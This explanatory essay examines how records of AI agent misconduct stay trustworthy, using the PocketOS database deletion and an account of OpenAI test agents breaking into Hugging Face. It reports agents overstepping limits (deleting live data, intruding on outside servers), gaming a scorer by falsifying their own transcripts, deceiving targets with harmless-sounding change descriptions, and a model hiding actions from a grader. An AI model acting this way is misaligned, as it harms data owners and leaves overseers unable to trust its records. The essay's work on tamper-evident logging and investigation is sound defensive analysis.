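# Keeping trustworthy records of AI misconduct when AI systems help keep them

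## What makes a record of AI misconduct trustworthy?

A record is information that a person or machine sets down during an activity and that somebody keeps as evidence of it. Records of AI misconduct are the logs, investigators' reports, database entries and archived papers from which people learn that an AI system did something its operators had not authorised. Calling this misconduct implies nothing about intent or blame.

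Most recent cases involve agents, which are AI models that act through tools over many steps, for example by running commands or browsing the web. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) highlights that agents, unlike earlier generative AI, act directly on the systems they connect to. A chatbot's bad answer stays on the screen for anyone to read, but if an agent wrongly erases a disk, the owner has to work out afterwards what happened.

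Cases of AI misconduct range from the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to individuals losing their work. Tom's Hardware reported that an agent asked to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes (*Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). AI systems also do a growing share of the record-keeping, so a model helping with an investigation may be closely related to the model under investigation.

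### One deleted file, five stages

In an invented case, an insurance broker gives an agent access to its shared drive and asks it to free up space. The instructions forbid deleting anything in the customer folders. At 14:07 on a Tuesday, the agent deletes one customer's claim file. What anyone can know about the deletion ten years later depends on what happens at five stages.

ISO's *Information and documentation — Records management* (2016) calls for records to be created at the time of the event or soon afterwards, by people with direct knowledge of the facts or by the systems that routinely do the work. Nobody was watching the broker's drive or writing anything down at the time of the deletion, so only software could have recorded it. If the software kept no record, the earliest evidence is the customer's phone call three weeks later.

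The second stage is the log, a time-ordered list of events that a computer system writes automatically. In this case, the agent's software writes a transcript, which is the log of one agent run, and the file server adds a line to its own log with the account, the file, the time and the word "delete". The agent was working under an employee's login, so the server's line carries her name, and a reader with only that line would blame her. Servers also commonly overwrite old lines to save space. Readers can easily overlook that the model wrote much of the transcript, including messages about what it was supposedly doing.

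The broker's IT contractor then investigates by copying both logs, asking the agent what happened and writing up her findings. She may copy the wrong run, miss the line that matters or let the originals expire. She can at least read all of a single run, whereas AI developers have too many transcripts to read in full. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a developer's account of a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview, which described how it sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from training. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and several researchers reviewed the summaries and related transcripts. The researchers probably never saw anything the summariser left out. Bengio and colleagues warn that when AI oversees AI in this way, people may struggle to verify the oversight.

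The fourth stage is the report or database entry. The broker writes to the customer, a journalist hears of it, an incident database adds a page, and each text is usually shorter than the one before. A real event shows how much of this work AI already does. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, made a single call to the cloud provider Railway that deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), consists mainly of a summary and a paragraph explaining why the event counts as an incident, both labelled "[AI generated]". The event's entry in the AI Incident Database, a separate public catalogue, lists one report, PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026).

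The last stage is the historical account, written later by someone who was not there and who relies on what archivists selected and earlier writers repeated. AI is beginning to be used at this stage too. InterPARES, an international research project on trustworthy digital records led by the archival scholar Luciana Duranti, is devoting its current phase to the use of AI in archives. *Trusted Data Forever* (2022) states the project's aim that AI should carry out archival functions in a way that keeps the trustworthiness of records protected and verifiable.

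PocketOS is already a warning about the last two stages, because the published accounts disagree on whether the company got its data back. The OECD entry lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". Railway told Live Science that it had restored the data (*'I violated every principle I was given'*). IANS Research's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) reports that PocketOS recovered from a three-month-old offsite backup, which took more than three days and left significant gaps. Timing may explain some of the disagreement, but a historian with only these three texts could not tell how much.

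Two accounts of the PocketOS deletion differ on the wording of a rule, and the difference affects whether the agent broke it. After the deletion, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself, and it produced a text listing the rules it had broken. *AI agents behaving badly*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, quotes one that begins "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a program that tracks changes to code, but the deletion was a call to a cloud provider, so the rule as quoted arguably did not cover it. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, describes a ban on destructive or irreversible commands in general, which plainly would cover it. PocketOS may also have had broader rules, since Crane wrote that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules. Settling the question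 requires reading the configuration file itself rather than any of the retellings.

### Five properties that can fail separately

Archivists had terms for these problems long before AI agents existed. In the mid-1990s, Duranti's *Reliability and Authenticity* used medieval practice to introduce the central distinction between whether a record's content can be trusted (reliability) and whether the record has been tampered with (authenticity). A seal on a charter could assure later readers that nobody had tampered with it, but not that the transaction it described had taken place. For that, they relied on who had written the charter and by what procedure.

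This second quality is reliability. For Duranti, a record is reliable when people can treat it as the fact it stands for, as an official treats a certificate of citizenship. Reliability comes from a complete form, which usually means at least a date and a signature, and a controlled procedure of creation. Users need to know that somebody competent made the record reasonably soon after the facts, with a duty or a direct interest to get it right. For logs, reliability depends on whether the process that made the entry had access to the facts. The broker's file server had that access because it carried out the deletion. If the contractor questions the agent the next morning in a fresh session without the transcript, the agent has no access to those facts. If it answers that it took the folder for a duplicate, that statement is unreliable even if it happens to be true.

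The signature is meant to make a person responsible for the content. Duranti (2025) points out in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives* that existing legal frameworks do not treat an AI system as the responsible author of anything, so nobody is responsible for a model's summary until a person signs it.

*The Reliability, Accuracy and Authenticity of Digital Records* (Duranti, 2007) defines accuracy as the exactness and correctness of a record's content. If the server's clock is an hour slow, the log will put the 14:07 deletion at 13:07, even though a sound, routine process wrote the line and nobody has touched it since. According to a passage in the older glossary of the Society of American Archivists, archivists usually infer accuracy from reliability and verify the content only when reliability is very low. This is a sensible way to save effort with administrative files, but it works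 badly for agent transcripts, which mix lines the system logs automatically with sentences the model writes, because the two deserve quite different degrees of trust.

ISO defines a record as authentic if it is what it purports to be, and if the purported author created or sent it at the purported time. Suppose the contractor runs the task again to reproduce the fault, then files the new transcript under the old name. The new transcript is accurate about the second run and nobody has altered it, but it is inauthentic because it is filed as the record of Tuesday's run.

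Integrity is the quality of being whole and unaltered since creation. InterPARES treats it as a component of authenticity, while ISO lists it separately. The separate listing is more useful here because a record can be authentic but damaged. If an export cuts off the last page of Tuesday's transcript, the rest is still from the right system and has the right date, but it is incomplete. The Society of American Archivists' entry on *integrity* calls the concept relative, since faded ink hardly matters but the loss of a page with authorising signatures matters a great deal. The Digital Preservation Coalition's *What is a record* allows additions if they are authorised, explicit and traceable, so the contractor may write comments in the margin on those terms. A hash, a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably when the data change, can reveal an alteration to a digital file.

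The Society of American Archivists' entry on *completeness* defines a complete record as one that has all its required parts at creation. Logs need a wider definition, in which a log is complete if it contains everything the system should have recorded. If the broker's transcript service lost its connection from 14:05 to 14:09, every surviving entry may be true, authentic and intact, but the deletion is missing. The Society's entry also distinguishes completeness from sufficiency, since a form can have every box filled and still not collect enough information. The server's log is insufficient in this way because it has no field for the agent's instructions, so a reader can find a deletion in it but can't tell whether the deletion was misconduct.

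Protecting a log from change is therefore only part of making it trustworthy. An electronic message from an uncontrolled process, Duranti wrote, "does not become reliable when electronically sealed or time stamped". For example, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had been told to take only read-only actions, but needed information it could get only by posting a comment on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It issued a command that would have posted the comment and, in the same line, printed the message "(dry run — not actually posting)". A safeguard blocked the command, and the model then claimed the attempt had been an accident. Even a perfectly preserved log of that run would contain a false statement. Anthropic found clearly dishonest behaviour of this kind in fewer than 0.0002% of completions, and no clear instance in the final model.

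Duranti concluded that authentic but unreliable records are of no use to anyone. That seems too strong for AI misconduct. The printed message can't show whether the comment was posted, but an authentic copy of it is excellent evidence that the model produced a false message, which is what an investigator would most want to know. The command beside it shows that the message was false. If the log had kept only the messages, the run would have looked harmless.

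### What a transcript contains

A full transcript contains the model's inputs (its standing instructions, the user's request and the files it read), its actions, their results and, where the developer keeps it, the model's written reasoning. Duranti gives a similar list from an archival perspective, using the term paradata for information about the procedures, tools and people that produced a record. For AI systems in operation, she lists inputs, settings, the intermediate data leading up to a decision, actions and effects, and adds that the crucial information lies in the relations between these items. The broker therefore needs more than copies of the rule and the delete command. Agent software often shortens a long history to fit the model's limits, so the contractor needs to know whether the rule was still among the inputs when the command went out.

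Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the working that a model writes out before it answers or acts. It reads like a statement of motive, and investigators rely on it heavily. Researchers test it by planting a hint at the answer in a question and checking whether a model that relies on the hint mentions doing so. In work that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews, reasoning models that relied on the hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Another method is to remove written steps and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied step-by-step tests to 16 models and found wide variation. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary to the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained specifically to reason, 74 to 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on the sixth, which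 consisted of medical questions.

However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. This gives some reason to trust the reasoning recorded during long and difficult misconduct, such as working around a series of security barriers. It helps less with the broker's file, because deleting a folder takes one short command, which a model can issue with hardly any written reasoning.

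Anthropic reports similarly mixed results for Mythos Preview. Its reasoning text was generally readable and predictive of its actions. But when researchers examined the model's internal states during unwanted actions, they regularly found representations of rule violation and concealment, even where the written reasoning gave no clear sign of them. In one training episode, evidence suggested that the model worked out internally how to hide certain actions from the program grading it, and none of this appeared in the text. Written reasoning is therefore good evidence of misconduct when it contains something damning, but finding nothing damning in it is only weak evidence that the model behaved well.

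An explanation that the agent gives afterwards is weaker still. Replit's agent, which wiped live data during a freeze on changes in 2025, wrote that it had panicked, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). The PocketOS agent wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying", and the law professor's agent attributed the error to its own carelessness. Live Science notes that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and from the conversation in front of them, and that agents can be sycophantic. The people asking in these cases had just lost their data, so one would expect the model to produce an apology whatever the cause. The text can still be useful as a lead. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) quotes Crane saying that the agent listed the specific safety rules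 it had violated, and anyone with the configuration file can check such a list.

### Four causes of failure

An accident is a loss that nobody intended and that is unrelated to what the record contains. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because, according to Crane, they were stored close enough together for one call to erase both. A log stored in the same place would have been erased too.

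Error is different because the record exists, but a person or program unintentionally got it wrong. Examples include the slow clock and a summary that turns a rule about git commands into a rule about all commands.

The third cause is the interest of a custodian, meaning whoever holds a record and controls access to it. Crane wrote that he had contacted legal counsel and was "documenting everything". Railway had an interest in protecting its reputation for keeping customers' data safe. These interests could have influenced what each of them kept and published, even if neither said anything false.

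The newest cause of untrustworthy records is alteration by the AI system itself. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that early versions of the model kept some of their file changes out of git's change history, where a programmer would look for them. Anthropic describes such actions as very rare. They are still a different kind of problem from a full disk, because the system was shaping the evidence of its own actions.

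The cause of a gap determines how much a reader can infer from the remaining entries. Accidents delete entries regardless of their content, so those that remain are usually a fair sample. A custodian with a stake in the outcome, or an agent that can write to its own log, is likely to remove the entries that matter. The broker's four missing minutes look the same in either case. If the transcript service dropped every customer's connection at 14:05, the gap is probably an accident. If it dropped only this connection, and the agent could write to the log, the contractor has a second incident to investigate. She can check this in an afternoon if the service logged its outages.

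## What happened to the records when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

The people who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had records of more than a thousand long runs to read, compared with the one short run that the broker's contractor had. The agents had put false entries in some of these records. The investigators used a model that had taken part in the attack to read most of the material for them.

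In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an 898-task test of hacking ability. Each task requires an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. About 95% of the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

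The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could all reach Artifactory, a server from which they installed software. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help there, and others replied. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly in the hope of learning how the test's scorer worked. They began with login credentials that users had left exposed online, and by 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Most of these numbers come from the main outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

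OpenAI already had records of an earlier board. Agents had begun leaving notes for each other in Artifactory in May, and an internal team saw some of this activity late that month. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the next alert, on 5 July, did not recognize the board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate was made in hindsight, but it suggests that the agents' reasoning contained enough evidence to alert someone monitoring it.

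When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, it cleared the first board from the service. But it had preserved the old server's storage, which is presumably how it later dated the first post to 17:06 UTC on 12 May in its timeline. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. For the rest of that period, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

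### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it when it announced the break-in on 16 July. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, from which the company concluded that the attacker was an autonomous system of AI agents, but it could not tell which model they ran on. The log covered what the agents did on Hugging Face's servers and which credentials they touched, which is what a company needs to repair the damage. It did not include the agents' instructions or reasoning, so Hugging Face had no direct evidence that they were trying to pass a test.

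OpenAI had its agents' instructions and reasoning, but did not know that the agents had broken into anything outside the company. On 17 July, after learning of the announcement, it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Two days later, it stopped the tests because of an alert about unusual activity on its research servers. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after a break-in on its own systems. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible.

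Matching credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, because the agents had found some of theirs in public, where another attacker could have found them too. But Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same third-party account, which would be a remarkable coincidence if someone else were responsible. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement the next day.

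Hugging Face's log is especially valuable because OpenAI did not hold it, though the agents may have been able to reach it, since they had gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's first disclosure, on 16 July, is also useful because it was written before either company knew of the connection. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to the longer post-mortem that Hugging Face published later in July, so the agreement between that post-mortem and OpenAI's account is weaker corroboration than it looks.

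### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, which it attested were unredacted. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request more data, but they could not fetch it themselves or run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

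OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI added, on whether the test's design contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well the company had investigated itself. It also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own research systems, which peaked on 19 July.

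OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general account of these terms. It let the investigators quote only thirty extracts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. It also cut some figures to protect intellectual property. In return, the investigators could state whether the cuts mattered. They state at the start of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free access to OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

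Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this informal pressure affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims, though their numbers are probably more reliable than their tone.

OpenAI saw several drafts of the investigators' report, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before both came out on 26 August. The two reports differ on some details. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent finding two working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July, while OpenAI counts fourteen. OpenAI also dates the second message board to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while the investigators date it to about 23:00.

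The seven-hour difference probably comes from two readings of the same events. According to the investigators, an agent discovered that it could create folders in Artifactory, experimented for seven hours, and only then used a folder's name to ask for help. The server logged each folder's creation, but one has to read the agent's transcript to know whether it meant a folder as a message.

### False entries in the transcripts

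Agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the software. But they had read the academic paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so they wanted transcripts that looked like honest successes. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that all their effort did nothing for their scores.

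At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained altered records of actions, where an entry did not match what had happened. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations were visible in the same transcripts. A search for subtler or more extensive falsification found none.

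These entries were false from the moment the system wrote them, so they are unreliable even if nobody has changed them since.

Many agents also wanted to erase existing entries, because their transcripts already contained evidence of cheating. Some edited or deleted log files they could reach, but this didn't affect OpenAI's transcripts, which came from a separate logging system. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent succeed in erasing past entries from a real transcript. They concede that perfect tampering might be undetectable, but argue that if it had occurred, they would expect to see some cases between it and the crude tests.

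This is a good argument for the days up to 13 July, when agents were announcing their advances on a board the investigators could read. It is much weaker for the following week. By 19 July agents had administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until the 20th. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but they could not rule that out, or that agents had successfully erased material from the transcripts.

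OpenAI's timeline records that at 17:11 UTC on 19 July, somebody deleted programs and storage volumes that agents had created on OpenAI's systems, and performed a "cleanup". Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. The timeline does not identify who deleted the material. If the agents did it, they removed evidence that an investigator would have wanted to examine, whatever their reason.

OpenAI's description of the tampering is also more reassuring than METR's. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with 96 altered transcripts. Graders and monitors may use a different copy, or OpenAI may have meant only attempts to change earlier entries. But the investigators guessed that a scorer looking for cheating would have read transcripts like the ones they had. Only OpenAI had seen both reports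 before publication, so no one else was in a position to explain the difference.

Wherever the investigators saw agents explain in their written reasoning why they wanted to alter transcripts, the aim was to trick the automated scorer, not people. The agents did not seem interested in disguising the reasoning itself, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why, but one of their suggestions is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning, so the agents may never have learned to hide it. The agents' clearest attempts to mislead people were aimed at Hugging Face and other targets, and included attaching harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes.

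Any agent could also post on the message board under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing their messages digitally, which let readers check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. By the end of that day, nineteen agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators had to identify the author of each of the tens of thousands of unsigned messages by finding the transcript of the agent that wrote it.

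### Tracing a hundred messages

The investigators used the same tracing to test how complete the transcripts were. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, leaving out file fragments, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the author of each. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the AI agent found the authors of only three. OpenAI found six in a more detailed search. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the dataset held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

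The missing transcripts had already led to misunderstandings. The investigators had thought the label "PHASEONE" referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to one of the main organisers on the board.

For that visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. It had selected them by a simple search for the board's address, which does not depend on anyone's idea of what an intrusion looks like. The investigators drew another 100 random messages, all from 7 to 13 July. This time the AI agent traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to an agent but not to a specific action. It could not find an author for the last one. (The published breakdown of the six adds up to seven, perhaps because one message fits two of the categories.)

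Of the 100 sampled messages, 99 apparently came from agents in the dataset, so Wijk and colleagues believe those agents were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. But an agent can be in the dataset while part of its transcript is missing. Only 93 messages had a matching action, so the investigators estimate that they captured a bit over 90% of agent activity on the board. With a sample of 100, these estimates have a margin of error of several percentage points.

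Some of the gaps have known causes. An unknown fraction of the transcripts end too early, and one of the sampled messages was sent about three and a half hours after its author's transcript stops. Others are missing entries because the agent's computing environment was reset to an earlier state, which removed recent entries from both the transcript and the agent's memory. One agent remarked in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it had written but did not remember sending, which were still on the board but missing from its transcript.

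The test works because different systems produced the board and the transcripts, so a loss in one is unlikely to coincide with a loss in the other. But because it starts from messages on one board, it misses messages that somebody deleted before OpenAI made its copy and agents that communicated only elsewhere. Both OpenAI and the investigators found agents exchanging files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory. The investigators' understanding was consistent with that estimate, but they did not check it carefully.

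The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed these from moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by checking the computer's clock, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid known times and predicted them from the neighbouring ones. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. They also never learned why a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, though they suspect that some outside process killed those agents.

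### A reader related to the suspects

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading. Reading 1,300 transcripts of even that length would take one person more than thirty years of full-time work. OpenAI's internal investigation was larger still, with more than seven billion logs, according to a company figure that the evidence lawyer Losey cites in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*.

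Wijk and colleagues therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators spot-checked as best they could. The investigators found that one agent had missed a large amount of data while preparing an early figure, and that another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They took a while to catch some of the errors, and expect that others remain.

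Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it sound like routine diagnostics. The Sol agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second Sol agent review the behaviour, and it suggested that the first Sol agent may have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

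The investigators nearly missed the altered transcripts too. An early search for deception missed them, and the investigators came across examples only in follow-up work on their third visit. They then searched specifically for tampering, which led to the 96 cases. Even that search missed alterations by the agent that had founded the message board, so the true number is probably higher.

Nobody noticed Sol lying in its analysis, but Wijk and colleagues are not confident that they would have detected it. They note that the same model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be out of scope, and that reading about this cooperation might have made it more inclined to collude. This most weakens the finding that agents only rarely reasoned about deceiving people, because Sol carried out the search, and a charitable or dishonest reader would also have reported few cases. OpenAI's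 researchers had a similar impression, but they too relied at least partly on automated monitoring.

The investigators defend their use of AI by saying that a similar investigation without it would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They also think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. The volume of data is a convincing reason to use AI, but not to use Sol in particular. A model from another developer would have had no such tie to the suspects, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential transcripts, which it might understandably refuse to do.

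Hugging Face first tried to analyse its attack log with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own servers. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it, so if the filters had been less strict, it might have unknowingly given the evidence to a model closely related to the attacker.

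Losey argues that when AI helps reconstruct an attack, organisations should preserve that work as well, including the model's configuration, the data it reviewed and the conclusions people drew. The METR investigation illustrates why. The investigators mention early searches they no longer recall, and they lost track of which agent had written one of the thoughts they report. They couldn't always go back and check, because the transcripts stayed at OpenAI.

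### METR's catalogue of earlier incidents

A version of METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* from before the July attack lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs. Twenty-five involved both deception and overreach, meaning that the agent knowingly exceeded its task. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, if anyone had applied it.

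The incidents came from places where somebody was already looking. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, and companies taking part in an assessment shared two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, and METR used an AI agent to search for them. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. An agent that erased its traces effectively would also be unlikely to end up in the catalogue.

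The July transcripts add no confirmed case of erasure. They do make intact logs weaker evidence that monitoring works, because a monitor that relied on the altered entries would have read false information. It would probably still have caught these agents, because they discussed what they were doing at length in their written reasoning.

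## How can a log show that nothing in it was changed?

Agents gained administrator access to the server that held OpenAI's message board, and the METR investigators could not rule out that the agents altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators could have checked if somebody had regularly sent a few bytes computed from the board's contents to a place the agents could not reach. A log protected this way is tamper-evident, which means that later changes can be detected but are not prevented. Cryptographers had worked out the main techniques by 2009, but most agent software still uses none of them.

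### From one hash to a chain

The short fingerprints called hashes come from a public calculation, the hash function, which works on a file of any length. Most of the designs below use SHA-256, whose output is always 256 bits (32 bytes, or 64 hexadecimal digits). The SHA-256 hash of the character "1" begins 6b86b273 and the hash of "2" begins d4735e3a, so even a tiny change to the input gives an unrelated result. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to an unknown file, or to construct a second file with the same hash. (Somebody who can guess the contents can check the guess, so hashing does not hide a short or predictable file.)

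Hashing each log entry separately would reveal an edit, but not a missing entry or a change of order. A hash chain deals with both by mixing the previous result into each new one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ entry i)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the insurance broker's file server kept such a chain on the Tuesday when the agent deleted the claim file, and somebody later changed "delete" to "open" in entry 3. The hashes below are invented and only four digits long.

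| Entry | Original hash | Correct hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 14:02, list customer folder | 3fa9 | 3fa9 |
| 2. 14:05, open claim file | c07b | c07b |
| 3. 14:07, delete claim file | 91de | 28f4 |
| 4. 14:09, report free space | 5e22 | b6c0 |

If the editor changes only the text, a checker who recalculates the third hash gets 28f4 but finds 91de in the file. Overwriting 91de with 28f4 moves the mismatch to entry 4. If the editor overwrites that hash too, the file is consistent again, and only a person who knows that the chain used to end in 5e22 can tell that it was changed.

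A chain therefore gives little protection against a custodian who controls the whole file. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured about 48 microseconds per chained entry in a Python prototype, so a custodian could rewrite a million entries in under a minute. A custodian could also cut entries off the end without recalculating anything. When the researchers tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, the chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, because no later entry held its hash. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, concludes that a successful check of a chain cannot rule out a complete rewrite unless an independent party holds a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of what the log contained at a given moment.

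### Publishing the latest hash

The remedy is to store the latest hash where the custodian cannot change it. If the broker's server had emailed 5e22 to the customer on Tuesday evening, the customer could have proved it if anyone at the broker later rewrote the four entries. The email would have revealed nothing about the log's contents.

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta developed this idea in 1991 for a slightly different purpose, to keep the staff of a time-stamping service from backdating documents for a bribe. Customers sent the service only a hash of each document, and the service linked each certificate to the one before, so a backdated certificate would not fit into the chain. Surety, the company that grew out of this work, later printed hashes in the New York Times, so a forger would have had to replace every library's copy of the newspaper.

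Haber and Stornetta state in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that the scheme's security depends on one-way hash functions and on the reliable availability of certain hash values. The second condition is easy to neglect, but a published hash is useless if nobody can find it ten years later or show that it belonged to this log.

Publishing a hash of the log also protects only the entries made before it. If hashes are published hourly, a custodian can still rewrite up to an hour of entries undetected. Hourly hashes of OpenAI's message board, held by another company, would have exposed any change made on 19 or 20 July to a message more than an hour old. They would not have exposed messages that an intruder forged before the next hash was published.

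Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) point out that a published hash proves only that a document existed by the time the hash was published. To show that an entry is no older than it appears, the log has to include something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices. This precaution matters less for misconduct, where the usual worry is that somebody changed the log afterwards, but it would expose an innocent-looking transcript that a company had prepared in advance.

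### Erasing old keys

An intruder may alter the log between two publications, and would probably start with the entries that recorded the break-in. In 1997, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a property they called forward integrity, which means that a break-in today should not let anyone forge yesterday's entries. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to achieve this with little computation on a machine that an attacker may eventually capture.

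The logger attaches a code to each entry, which it calculates from the entry and a secret key. Nobody can produce a valid code without the key. After each entry, the logger hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one:

K(i+1) = H(K(i))

An intruder who breaks in after entry 3 finds K(4) and can forge everything from entry 4 onwards. Forging entry 3 would take K(3), which is no longer on the machine and can't be recovered from K(4), because nobody can run the hash function backwards. A trusted person elsewhere keeps K(1) and can use it to calculate every later key and check every code. Schneier and Kelsey's method also stops the intruder from reading the earlier entries.

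The protection fails if a copy of the old keys survives. This is a risk with agents because operators often run them in virtual machines and save snapshots they can restore. Resetting some agents' environments during the July tests would have restored the old keys of any logger inside them. An intruder can still cut off the end of the log, so the checker needs another way to know how long the log should be.

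More importantly for AI misconduct, whoever keeps the first key, K(1), can forge the entire log. The scheme protects a company against intruders, including its own AI agent. An outside auditor would have to hold K(1) for the scheme to also protect the public against the company.

### Merkle trees

Hash chains are also slow to check. To prove that one entry belongs to a chain with a known final hash, a custodian has to produce every entry after it, on average half the log. A company with millions of confidential transcripts is unlikely to agree to disclose that much.

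A Merkle tree solves this by hashing entries in pairs. For eight entries, the logger first hashes each one to get A to H. It then hashes A and B together to get AB, does the same for the other pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | ABCDEFGH |
| Halves | ABCD, EFGH |
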